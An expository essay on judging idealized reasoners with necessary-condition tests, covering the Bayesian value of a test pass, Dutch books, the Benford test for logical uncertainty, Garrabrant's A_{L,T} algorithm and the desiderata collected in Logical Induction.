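# Judging idealized reasoning through necessary-condition tests

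## What a necessary condition can and cannot show about a reasoner

An idealized reasoner is a mathematically specified reasoner or agent that theorists study to learn what it would believe or do, regardless of whether anyone could build it. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use such reasoners to make claims about good reasoning that are exact enough to prove or refute. They have no agreed definition of good reasoning to measure a candidate against, but they do have firm judgments about particular cases. For example, a good reasoner should not accept bets that guarantee it a loss, and it should not keep giving a 30% chance to things that turn out to happen 80% of the time.

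Much of the field works backwards from judgments like these. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happened in the study of uncertainty about mathematics. Researchers were unsure what would count as a satisfactory solution, so they listed properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, called desiderata (singular desideratum), and then looked for patterns and conflicts among them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all five of the paper's authors worked, gives a blunter account in its announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. With no theory to guide them, researchers use intuition to find properties that seem desirable, and then check which ones are possible.

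A necessary-condition test is a pass-or-fail check for one property that every good reasoner should have. Failure therefore counts against a candidate, but a candidate that passes may still not be a good reasoner.

### Some things a good reasoner should get right

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims whose truth follows from what one already knows but which one has not worked out. For example, the definition of pi determines whether its 10^100th digit is a 7, but someone who has not calculated the digit can still be unsure. An unseen coin toss is different, because one can find out how it landed only by looking. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced the subject with the example of a person who knows a program but not its output. No satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed at the time. Intuitively, a good reasoner with no shortcut for computing the digit of pi should assign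 a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

Suppose a friend says there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. Either number could be reasonable on its own, but no probability distribution includes both, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution includes them all.

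Incoherence can cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns 51% to a claim and 51% to its negation. This person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer spends $1.02 to get $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the probabilities a reasoner states, on which the reasoner loses money whatever happens.

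Calibration is a property of a forecaster's track record. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The Brier score for the same forecasts is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

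### Why a failure settles more than a pass

If Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, having a trunk is a necessary condition of being an elephant. The conditional is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that if Nellie has no trunk, she is not an elephant, so a missing trunk refutes the claim that she is one. Having a trunk would prove the claim only if it were also a sufficient condition, meaning that only elephants had trunks, but a stone statue can have one.

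If every good reasoner passes a test, a single failure rules a candidate out. A candidate that passes may still not be a good reasoner, just as a statue can have a trunk without being an elephant.

Logically, a necessary condition can be uninformative. On the textbook reading of "if", any truth is a necessary condition of any other claim. For example, elephants have four legs only if the sun is made of gas. A test of reasoning can be necessary in the same way. If every candidate passes, then all the good ones do, but passing doesn't help distinguish them from the bad ones.

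The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man called Lambert, who is good at predicting which seminars will be good and attends those. His presence is a reason to think a seminar is good, even if he sits silent. But it is not why the seminar is good, and bringing him to a dull one would not improve it. Similarly, passing most tests of reasoning is a sign of good reasoning but doesn't make the reasoning good, so a designer can build a system that passes such a test without reasoning well.

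### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test can be evidence of good reasoning without proving it, and Bayes' theorem gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are good reasoners, and good reasoners always pass. If half of the other 900 also pass, 100 of the 550 who pass are good reasoners, so the probability that a candidate who passes is good is about 18%. If only 5% of the others pass, 100 of the 145 who pass are good reasoners, and the probability is about 69%.

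In symbols, let π be the prior probability that a candidate is good (the letter here has nothing to do with the number pi). Let f be the false-pass rate, the probability that a candidate which is not a good reasoner passes anyway. Then

P(good | pass) = π / (π + (1 − π)f).

This formula depends on the test only through f. A pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by 1/f, which is 2 for the lax test and 20 for the strict one.

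A candidate that passes even a strict test is probably still not a good reasoner if good reasoners are rare enough. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, apply the same arithmetic to whether successful scientific theories are true. They start from a disease that 1 person in 1,000 has, and a test that never misses it but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. About 51 people in 1,000 test positive, and only one of them is ill. Good reasoners may well be rarer than 1 in 1,000 among the candidates one could write down, and nobody knows the actual rate. Magnus and Callender argue that the base rate creates a dilemma for anyone who infers a theory's truth from its success. Someone who knows the base rate must already have independent grounds for judging theories, so the argument from success is superfluous, while someone who doesn't know it has to assume a good part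 of what is in dispute. Philosophers still disagree about this. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, discusses Dawid and Hartmann's reply that the base-rate objection reconstructs only a limited part of the argument from success.

The dilemma is less damaging to tests of reasoners than it looks, because people with different priors can still agree on f, and therefore on how much a pass should change each person's confidence.

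In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) does not use the prior. On her account, data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have shown it to be false if it were. In the notation above, that probability is 1 − f, which is 50% for the lax test and 95% for the strict one. Mayo intends it to measure how well someone has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. She opposes Bayesians who weigh evidence only by comparing how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses.

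One of her complaints against them also applies to estimating f. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly favors "90% of swans are white" over that claim, yet one bird hardly tests the 90% claim. Similarly, if random guessers nearly always fail a test, that shows a low false-pass rate only for random guessers. The formula requires the rate among all the bad candidates that might turn up, including clever ones that nobody has thought of yet, and that rate is much harder to know.

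### Five tests, or one test five times

Suppose there are five tests, each with f = 0.5, and a bad candidate's results on them are independent. A bad candidate then passes all five with probability 1/32, so about 28 of the 900 bad candidates survive, and a candidate that passes everything has about a 78% chance of being good. If instead all five tests measure the same skill, so that the same 450 bad candidates pass each one, the last four tests eliminate no one and the probability stays at 18%.

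Most real batteries of tests presumably lie in between. If 90 of the 900 bad candidates share a trick that passes every test, and the rest pass independently at a rate that keeps f at 0.5 overall, five passes raise the probability to about 49%. Further tests of the same sort cannot raise it above 53%, because those 90 will pass them too.

Doctors face this problem when they repeat a screening test. In the bowel-cancer data in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, 129 of 1,299 people without cancer tested positive, about 10%. If a second test were independent of the first, only about 1 healthy person in 100 would test positive twice. Independence is the simplest assumption, but the review treats positive correlation as more plausible. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* proposes following a positive result with a different test. As a rule of thumb, this is sensible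 for testing reasoners too.

### Candidates built to pass

The value of f depends as much on where the candidates come from as on the test itself. When a designer knows the test and adjusts a candidate until it passes, a bad candidate is as sure to pass as a good one. Then f and the multiplier 1/f both approach 1, and the probability stays at about the 10% it started from, however strict the test would have been for candidates designed without knowledge of it. The crudest method is hard-coding, which means writing the expected answer into the candidate. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that their test is easy to pass that way. Overfitting, where a candidate matches the particular tests so closely that it does no better on new ones, raises f toward 1 more gradually.

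We can calculate how quickly a designer's adjustments reduce the value of a pass with a formula from Ioannidis (2005), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In that paper, u is the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers present as findings because of bias. For reasoners, u is the share of would-be failures that the designer's adjustments turn into passes, and the false-pass rate rises from f to f + u(1 − f). For the strict test with π = 0.10, a u of only 0.1 lowers the probability from 69% to 43%.

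This can happen without anyone cheating. A theorist who tries twenty bad designs on the strict test and keeps any that pass will end up with at least one about 64% of the time, if the results are independent. Magnus and Callender similarly argue that scientists chose the theories of mature science largely because they were successful, so almost all of them are successful whether or not they are true.

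Philosophers of science have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the positions. Ronald Giere held that facts used to construct a hypothesis cannot support it, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If someone draws many tickets and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn, the data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was based on them. Mayo gives the example of a class's average SAT score. A claim about the average that is computed from the scores is built to fit them, yet it could hardly be false. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*,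 goes further and argues that fitting known data can have an advantage of its own.

Howson and Mayo are right about their cases, but those cases differ from a test of a reasoner. The class average describes only the scores used to compute it, whereas calling a candidate a good reasoner is a claim about how it would answer questions that weren't on the test. Howson's urn supports a claim about unseen tickets only because we already trust the model of random draws and use the data to set one number in it. A designer with independent grounds for trusting a design could likewise tune one parameter to a test, but the tuning would add nothing to those grounds.

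In Patrick Maher's thought experiment, one person sees 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another person called all 99 correctly in advance and also predicts heads. Their lists are identical, but only the second person gives us a reason to believe the prediction, because a guesser would get all 99 calls right with probability (1/2)^99. The advance calls are evidence that the person's method is reliable, which is what we want to learn when we test a reasoner. A held-out test is valuable for the same reason, since it played no part in designing or adjusting the candidate.

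### When good reasoners fail

All the arithmetic above assumed that good reasoners always pass. If they pass only with probability s, the formula becomes

P(good | pass) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

*Creating falseness* gives a count that fits this case. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and a test passes 80 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones. Of the hypotheses that pass, 36% are false, only slightly more than the 31% for a test that also passes 45 false hypotheses but misses no true ones. The missed hypotheses make a bigger difference to what a failure shows. If the test missed no true hypotheses, a failure would be a refutation, but here 20 of the 875 hypotheses that fail are true, so a hypothesis that fails still has about a 2% chance of being true. Using several tests increases the number of good reasoners rejected. If each of five independent tests rejects a fifth of them, only about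 a third pass all five, and a theorist who requires a pass on every test rejects the rest.

Once s drops below f, a pass becomes evidence against the candidate, and this can happen with a respectable test. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that rational degrees of belief must leave no room for a Dutch book. A sensible reasoner gives 10% to the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible case, so a bookie who has done the calculation can pay the reasoner 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. If the digit is something else, the bookie can sell the reasoner the same ticket for 10 cents, and it is certain to be worthless. The reasoner faces a sure loss either way. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can be safe from this, as Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Logical Induction*, crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells.

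A reckless reasoner does better here than a sensible one. If it declares the chance of a 7 to be zero, it escapes the bookie whenever the digit is not a 7, which for distant digits is about nine times in ten. The main entry on Dutch books in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the same result: someone who must post odds on a logical claim that she cannot settle may be better off with 0 or 1 than with the middling value that her evidence supports. So for this one claim, s is zero among sensible reasoners with limited resources and f is about 0.9 among reckless ones, and the test wrongly ranks the reckless reasoners higher.

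A defender of the test can reply that it was meant only for ideal rationality, which includes logical omniscience. This reply preserves the claim that every good reasoner passes, but it means that nobody who has to calculate counts as a good reasoner. Ian Hacking and Eells preferred to weaken the test.

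## The Benford test: one probability that a good reasoner should reach

A reasoner that gives a sensible 10% to a distant digit of pi is vulnerable to a Dutch book. In 2015, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the Benford test, which favors that kind of answer, as a baseline for any method of assigning probabilities quickly. The test uses an infinite list of sentences, the nth of which is "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A reasoner has limited time for each sentence, and it passes if its probabilities converge to log₁₀(2), about 0.30103, as n grows.

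### Why about 30%

One arrow stands for exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. The exact rules are that 3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)). With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the result is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The first two sentences on the list are false because the numbers start with 2 and 7. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know whether the third is true.

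Benford's law gives a leading digit d the probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for a 1, 18% for a 2 and 5% for a 9. For the powers of 3 this is a theorem. The logarithm of 3ᵏ is k × 0.4771..., and the first digit is a 1 exactly when the part after the decimal point is below log₁₀(2). These fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall in that range. *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (2019) compares the law with the first billion powers of 2, 3 and 5 and calls its accuracy "uncanny". *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) explains that no sequence with polynomial growth follows the law, and that exponential growth doesn't guarantee it. The powers of 10, for example, all start with a 1.

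Every 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, but this doesn't prove that 30.1% of them start with a 1. They are a very sparse selection from the powers of 3, and a selection can be skewed. (The powers of 3 that start with a 7 are powers of 3 too.)

Even if 1 is the leading digit of 30% of the terms in a sequence, 30% may not be the best probability to give for a particular term. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (2018) points out that neighboring terms in such sequences depend strongly on each other. The powers of 9 follow Benford's law overall, but their leading 1s come in runs of six or seven. Someone who knows only that the previous power of 9 started with a 1 should give a probability of about 85% that the next one does too.

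The test depends on an unproved assumption that no fast program can tell the truth values of its sentences from flips of a coin that lands "true" 30.1% of the time. If there were a shortcut, a good reasoner that found it would fail the test, because its answers would move away from 30%. In the conference version of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the conjecture about frequencies "not too important", since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law could replace this one. Such a replacement would remove the need for the frequency conjecture, but one would still have to assume that the new sequence had no shortcut.

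The list has to be infinite because, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a program that searches through all possible proofs eventually gives the right answer, 0 or 1, to any single sentence that can be proved or disproved. The questions must therefore get harder as the program gets more time. In the formal version, a program has roughly T(N) steps for the Nth sentence in a list of all sentences, and T can grow as fast as 3↑ᵏN for some fixed number of arrows k. This limit is very generous, but the number of arrows in the questions keeps rising and eventually exceeds k.

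Convergence only constrains a reasoner's behavior in the limit of unlimited time, so a reasoner that answers 99% to the first billion Benford sentences can still pass.

### Hard-coding, and an exception in the first version

A program hard-coded to return log₁₀(2) for every sentence passes the Benford test perfectly, even though it gives "1 + 1 = 2" only a 30% chance. Garrabrant and colleagues say the difficulty lies in passing "in a natural way".

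The first version of the test, which Garrabrant published in May 2015 in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, was slightly harder to cheat on. It used the Ackermann numbers A(n) = n↑ⁿn in place of 3↑ⁿ3. If n is a power of 10, then so is A(n), and its first digit is 1. The correct probability was therefore 1 at n = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0.30103 everywhere else, so a program that always returns log₁₀(2) fails this version. One reader objected that A(n) is even whenever n is even. Garrabrant answered that this affects the last digit, not the first. The reader was still right to look for such patterns, since any regularity that did affect the first digit would change the correct answer.

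A later post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* switched to 3↑ⁿ3 so that one answer would be right throughout, which makes the definitions tidier. Garrabrant says in that post that the change doesn't weaken the test. But it does weaken it for the program that always gives the same answer, which fails the old test and passes the new one.

### Testing every sequence that looks random

Garrabrant and colleagues generalized the test to rule out stored answers. To pass, a reasoner must find the correct probability for every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin, whatever the bias. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern.

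Let S be an infinite set of sentences, each of which is provable or disprovable in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A program must be able to recognize the members of S within the time limit. Now let W be any other fast program, k(W) bits long, that selects some of the sentences in S. Among the first m sentences that W selects, let r(m, W) be the fraction that are provable. Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences W selects,

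|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

In other words, no simple way of selecting sentences produces a frequency that stays away from p. The bound includes √m because the fraction of heads in m coin flips typically misses the coin's bias by an amount proportional to 1/√m. Larger misses occur occasionally in an infinite sequence of flips, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, the factor √(log log m) is just enough to cover them. The factor k(W) allows for selection programs that are long enough to contain a list of true sentences. With these allowances, a sequence of real coin flips satisfies the definition with probability 1, and a bound that shrank any faster would exclude some real coins.

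This definition is itself a necessary-condition test, applied to sequences instead of reasoners. Garrabrant says in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that he needs it only "as a necessary condition" for looking random. If the definition also admits some sequences that a stricter test would reject, the generalized test only becomes more demanding.

Suppose the even-numbered sentences in a family are true half the time and the odd-numbered ones 10% of the time. Overall, 30% are true, so a reasoner that always answers 30% matches the overall frequency. If a 10-bit program selects the even-numbered sentences, their frequency of 0.50 differs from 0.30 by 0.20, but with c = 1 and m = 10,000 the bound allows a difference of only 0.15. A larger c only delays the violation. With c = 12, the bound has dropped to 0.19 by the millionth sentence. So the family is not an irreducible pattern with probability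 0.30. If each half looks random on its own, the generalized test requires answers of 50% for the even-numbered sentences and 10% for the odd-numbered ones. A reasoner that gives those answers has an expected Brier score of 0.17, against 0.21 for one that always answers 30%.

The program that always returns log₁₀(2) fails the generalized test, and this can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Repeatedly adding "it is not the case that it is not the case that" to the front of any provable sentence produces a sequence of provable sentences, which is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. Starting from a disprovable sentence gives a pattern with probability 0. No constant answer is right for both, and no finite table of stored answers can cover every provable starting sentence. In the conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues call passing "a fairly powerful property", because a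 reasoner must notice many kinds of mathematical patterns to pass.

### How the algorithm A_{L,T} chooses a probability

Their paper also gives an algorithm that passes the test, called A_{L,T}. T is the time limit, and L is a program that searches for a proof or disproof of a sentence. The algorithm works roughly like a statistician predicting a single event. It looks for a class of similar sentences, checks how often the ones it has already settled were true, and uses that frequency as its probability. The hard part is choosing the class, because every sentence belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

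For the Nth sentence, the candidate answers P are the fractions 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. X and Y are short programs that each recognize a class containing the sentence. X is the proposed class, and Y is a challenge to it. The algorithm goes through the sentences that belong to both classes, in order, and stops at the first one that L cannot settle in time. Q is the number it has settled, and F is the fraction of those that were provable. It then calculates

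B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ),

where K is the length of a program in bits. The first term penalizes complicated classes. The second measures how far P is from the observed frequency, in units of the miss that chance would allow.

For each P and each challenge Y, the algorithm finds the class X that meets the challenge with the smallest B. The score of P is the largest of these values over all Y, and the algorithm returns the P with the lowest score.

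Take an even-numbered sentence from the family above. Suppose the only available programs are "the whole family" and "the even-numbered sentences", each 10 bits long, and the algorithm has settled a million even-numbered sentences. If P is 0.30, the challenge "even-numbered" produces a frequency of 0.50 whichever class X is, and the cost is 0.20 × 1,000 / (10 × 1.62), or about 12.3. If P is 0.50, choosing "even-numbered" as X gives a frequency of 0.50 under both challenges, so the only cost is the length of X, which is 10. This is lower, so the algorithm chooses 0.50 over 0.30.

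It does so only because it has so much data. With 10,000 settled sentences, the penalty for the miss is about 1.3, which is less than the penalty of 10 for the length of the program, so the two answers tie. Even with a million sentences, every P within about 0.16 of the right answer ties for first place. With 100 million, that margin falls to about 0.017.

The proof that A_{L,T} passes makes this argument general. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognizes it. If P is the available fraction closest to p, the algorithm can answer every challenge with X = Z, and the definition of an irreducible pattern keeps the penalty below a constant C that doesn't depend on N. Now suppose that P is wrong by at least some fixed ε, and use Z as the challenge. Any class X that is C bits or longer has a penalty of at least C from its length alone, which leaves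 only finitely many shorter programs to check. For each of them, the frequency among the sentences it shares with S approaches p while √Q keeps growing, so the penalty for being wrong by ε eventually exceeds C. Therefore, for every ε, the algorithm always chooses an answer within ε of p from some point on.

The theorem about the generalized test relies on no unproved assumption, but the claim that A_{L,T} passes the original Benford test relies on the unproved assumption that the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, as the authors concede, because its loops multiply the time limit by about N⁴.

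### Why the approach modeled on Solomonoff induction failed

Garrabrant first adapted a more familiar approach, Solomonoff induction. This idealized method of prediction combines the predictions of every program that reproduces the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Its running time has no limit, so a June 2015 post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a bounded imitation. The algorithm works out the correct answers to an initial stretch of questions. It then draws programs at random, favoring short ones, until it finds one that quickly gets all those answers right, and uses that program to guess the next answer. The draw is random and the programs may use randomness too, so the algorithm's probability for a sentence is how often it would guess "true".

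There was good reason to expect this to work. If a program is accurate elsewhere but gives poor probabilities on the Benford sentences, one can modify it to guess "true" on those sentences 30.1% of the time. The modified program is slightly longer, but its advantage grows without limit as the sentences accumulate, so it should eventually outscore the original.

The problem is that the algorithm selects programs for answering all the questions correctly together. Consider the linking sentence "A(n) starts with a 1 if and only if A(A(n)) starts with a 1". A program that can calculate neither digit should assign this sentence a probability of 0.301² + 0.699², or about 58%. The question of whether A(A(n)) starts with a 1 comes much later, and by then a program has time to calculate the first digit of A(n).

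Suppose A(n) starts with a 1. The new sentence then has the same truth value as the linking sentence. If a program makes a fresh guess, its answers to the two sentences may differ, in which case one must be wrong and the algorithm will eventually discard the program. A program that copies its earlier guess avoids that risk, so the surviving programs are the ones that copy, and they output "true" about 58% of the time. When A(n) starts with another digit, the surviving programs reverse their earlier guess and output "true" about 42% of the time. The correct probability is 30% in both cases, because an uninformed guess is no evidence about A(A(n)).

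The first statement of this example was not quite right. Abram Demski, a coauthor of the paper, questioned it in the comments, and Garrabrant fixed it by restricting the questions to the linking sentences and the later Benford sentences. Demski agreed that this worked, though neither had written out a formal proof. Garrabrant suspected that a broader impossibility result holds for any program that scores other programs by how many answers they get right and then samples them by score and simplicity.

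According to Garrabrant, the failed algorithm passes a weak Benford test, in which the designer may assume that only the Benford sentences count. He admitted that this was not impressive. This is a clear false pass, because the weak test cannot detect a fault that appears only when the algorithm also answers other questions.

A_{L,T} avoids the problem because it scores probabilities within one class of sentences at a time, so being consistent with an old guess doesn't improve the score. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) develops this idea further with an algorithm that judges forecasters on sparse subsequences of their predictions, chosen to be independent of each other.

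### Do all good reasoners pass?

An algorithm built to pass a test provides little evidence about whether good reasoners in general would pass it. A result by Vadim Kosoy, another MIRI researcher, is more informative because it concerns predictors that Kosoy did not design with the Benford test in mind.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) treats the answer to an intractable problem as an uncertain quantity and asks what its expected value is for a reasoner with limited computing power. An earlier form of the idea, the optimal predictor scheme, is a fast predictor whose average error is at most negligibly higher than that of any other fast predictor. Kosoy adapted irreducible patterns to this setting. A problem is irreducible with expectation α if no fast program can select cases whose average answer differs noticeably from α. Kosoy proved that the constant answer α is an optimal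 predictor exactly when the problem is irreducible. Any two optimal predictors for the same problem give nearly the same answers, so every optimal predictor for an irreducible problem must be close to α.

In this setting, then, a predictor passes the test if it is as accurate as limited time allows. This supports the claim that passing is necessary for good reasoning, which A_{L,T} alone could not do. However, the setting does not exactly match the original test. Kosoy's definition covers a family of time limits and lets the selecting programs use randomness. It also guarantees closeness only on average over the inputs, so an optimal predictor could still give bad answers on rare inputs.

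### Undecidable sentences and coherence

An irreducible pattern contains only sentences that ZFC can prove or disprove. Many sentences are undecidable, meaning that ZFC can do neither, and no general procedure identifies them. *Benford Test with Gaps*, a 2015 post, covers the case where a pattern also includes some of these. Suppose the sentences look like the results of a random process that makes each one provable with probability p, disprovable with probability q and undecidable otherwise. The proposed test requires the reasoner's probabilities to approach the range from p to 1 − q. If a third of the sentences are of each kind, any answer between 1/3 and 2/3 is acceptable.

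One might want to demand p/(p + q), which is the frequency of provable sentences among those that have an answer, and is 1/2 in this example. The post proves that no reasoner can always achieve this. Take a reasoner M and replace the nth sentence with "either the original sentence is true, or M gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, the change affects only finitely many sentences, so M ought to converge to 1/2. But then it would go below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction. If M does go below 3/5 infinitely often, the added clause is true for every n, and one can prove each case by running M. Every sentence is then provable and M ought to converge to 1, but it keeps returning to values below 3/5. (The post gives 2/3 as the required limit in this second case. With the sentence worded as above it is 1, and the contradiction is the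 same.)

Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that passed even the weaker version with the range. A_{L,T} can handle undecidable sentences elsewhere in mathematics, and *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, a post from October 2015, describes this as an easy bonus. Within a class, however, the algorithm stops counting at the first sentence it cannot settle. It follows this rule because, if true sentences tend to have shorter proofs than false ones have disproofs, a count of the sentences settled so far will include too many true ones. But a single undecidable sentence then stops the count permanently, and the post on gaps suggests that the rule may also make it harder for such algorithms to be coherent.

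The largest gap in the results on A_{L,T} is that nobody showed it to be coherent. As one keeps adding double negations to a sentence, the algorithm's probabilities converge to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether they converge for an undecidable sentence. They left open whether any program could pass the generalized test and also converge on every sentence, and whether the limits could be coherent.

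These demands don't obviously conflict. Garrabrant observes in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that the generalized test concerns only sentences that have a proof or disproof, while the remaining difficulty concerns only those that have neither. One could use A_{L,T} for the first group and a coherent method for the second if there were a way to tell which group a sentence belongs to. Garrabrant also asked whether one predictor could pass the test while respecting logical relations between sentences before it had proofs of those relations. MIRI could report only separate solutions for frequencies and for logical relations until Garrabrant and colleagues combined them in *Logical Induction*.

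## Lists of desiderata for logical uncertainty, and conflicts among them

The Benford test checks one property. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many others for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) collects 17 of them. Some of the 17 conflict, so no reasoner could satisfy them all.

### Seventeen demands on a reasoner

The 17 desiderata fall roughly into six groups.

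| Group | What a good reasoner should do |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Have beliefs that would be coherent after unlimited thought; keep them approximately coherent before then; roughly obey Bayes' theorem; avoid Dutch books in practice |
| Learning | Give a claim the frequency with which similar claims are true; be calibrated; eventually predict as well as Solomonoff induction; approach certainty in "for every x" as the checked instances approach all instances |
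| Non-dogmatism | Avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 without a proof; give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list |
| Self-knowledge | Know what it knows; expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones |
| Efficiency | Use a computable method; run fast enough to be practical; spend effort on the claims that matter for a decision |
| Unusual questions | Answer sensibly when asked what would follow from a falsehood of mathematics; let old evidence support a new theory |

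Several of these desiderata are decades old. The statistician I. J. Good recognized by 1950 that a coherent reasoner must know every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time. The logician Haim Gaifman formalized coherence for logical sentences in 1964. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed another weaker form, and the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking.

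The demand to use frequencies applies to more than digits. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the example of whether a very large number N is prime. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln N numbers of that size are prime, so 1/ln N is a reasonable probability before one has tried any divisors. For a number near 10^100, that is about 0.4%.

The demand about old evidence comes from a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, yet physicists counted it as strong evidence for the theory. A perfect Bayesian would not become more confident in the theory on seeing this explanation, because it would have weighed every hypothesis against every known fact from the start. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield shows how logical uncertainty could help. In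 his example, someone has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the area of a ring, but not that the formula produces it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and still got the ring right, confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

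Corfield also thought the list neglected analogy, which he considers central to how mathematicians judge conjectures. Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial, well before a theorem justified this. Another commenter replied that how people use analogy is mostly a matter for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

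Some items on the list are not firm necessary conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt, for example, that a good reasoner must always know what it knows. Some knowledge may be implicit, and it is unclear how many layers of "knows that she knows" to require.

### Coherence in the limit

For sentences in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, call a probability assignment P coherent if it meets three conditions:

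- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a theorem.
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is contradictory.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

Gaifman showed that such an assignment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of settling every sentence. Undecidable sentences can have intermediate probabilities, but every provable sentence must have probability 1, however long its proof. No program can achieve this, so theorists require coherence only in the limit. Let M be a program that revises its probabilities as it runs, and let Mₙ(φ) be its probability for φ at stage n. If Mₙ(φ) converges to P(φ) for every sentence φ, then M computably approximates P, and the coherence requirement applies to P.

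### The Gaifman condition

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who checks more and more even numbers without finding an exception should presumably become more confident in it. Gaifman's condition asks for more than this. As the set of checked instances approaches the set of all instances, confidence in the general claim should approach certainty. In the formal version used by Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*,

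P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) and ... and φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞,

where t₁, t₂ and so on are all the terms that the language has for naming things. In arithmetic these can be the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on.

This condition and coherence together fix the probability of every sentence of arithmetic. The argument starts with sentences that contain no "for every" or "there is", such as 2 + 2 = 4. Peano arithmetic proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so by coherence the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones have probability 0.

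Suppose P already gives probability 1 to the true instances of "for every x, φ(x)" and 0 to the false ones. If the general sentence is true, all its instances have probability 1, and so does "φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)" for every n. By the Gaifman condition, the general sentence then has probability 1 too. If the general sentence is false, it implies a false instance, which has probability 0, so it also has probability 0. A sentence that begins with "there is an x" is the denial of one that begins with "for every x", so it too has probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

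One can rewrite any sentence of arithmetic with its quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") first, and then add them back one at a time. P must therefore give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

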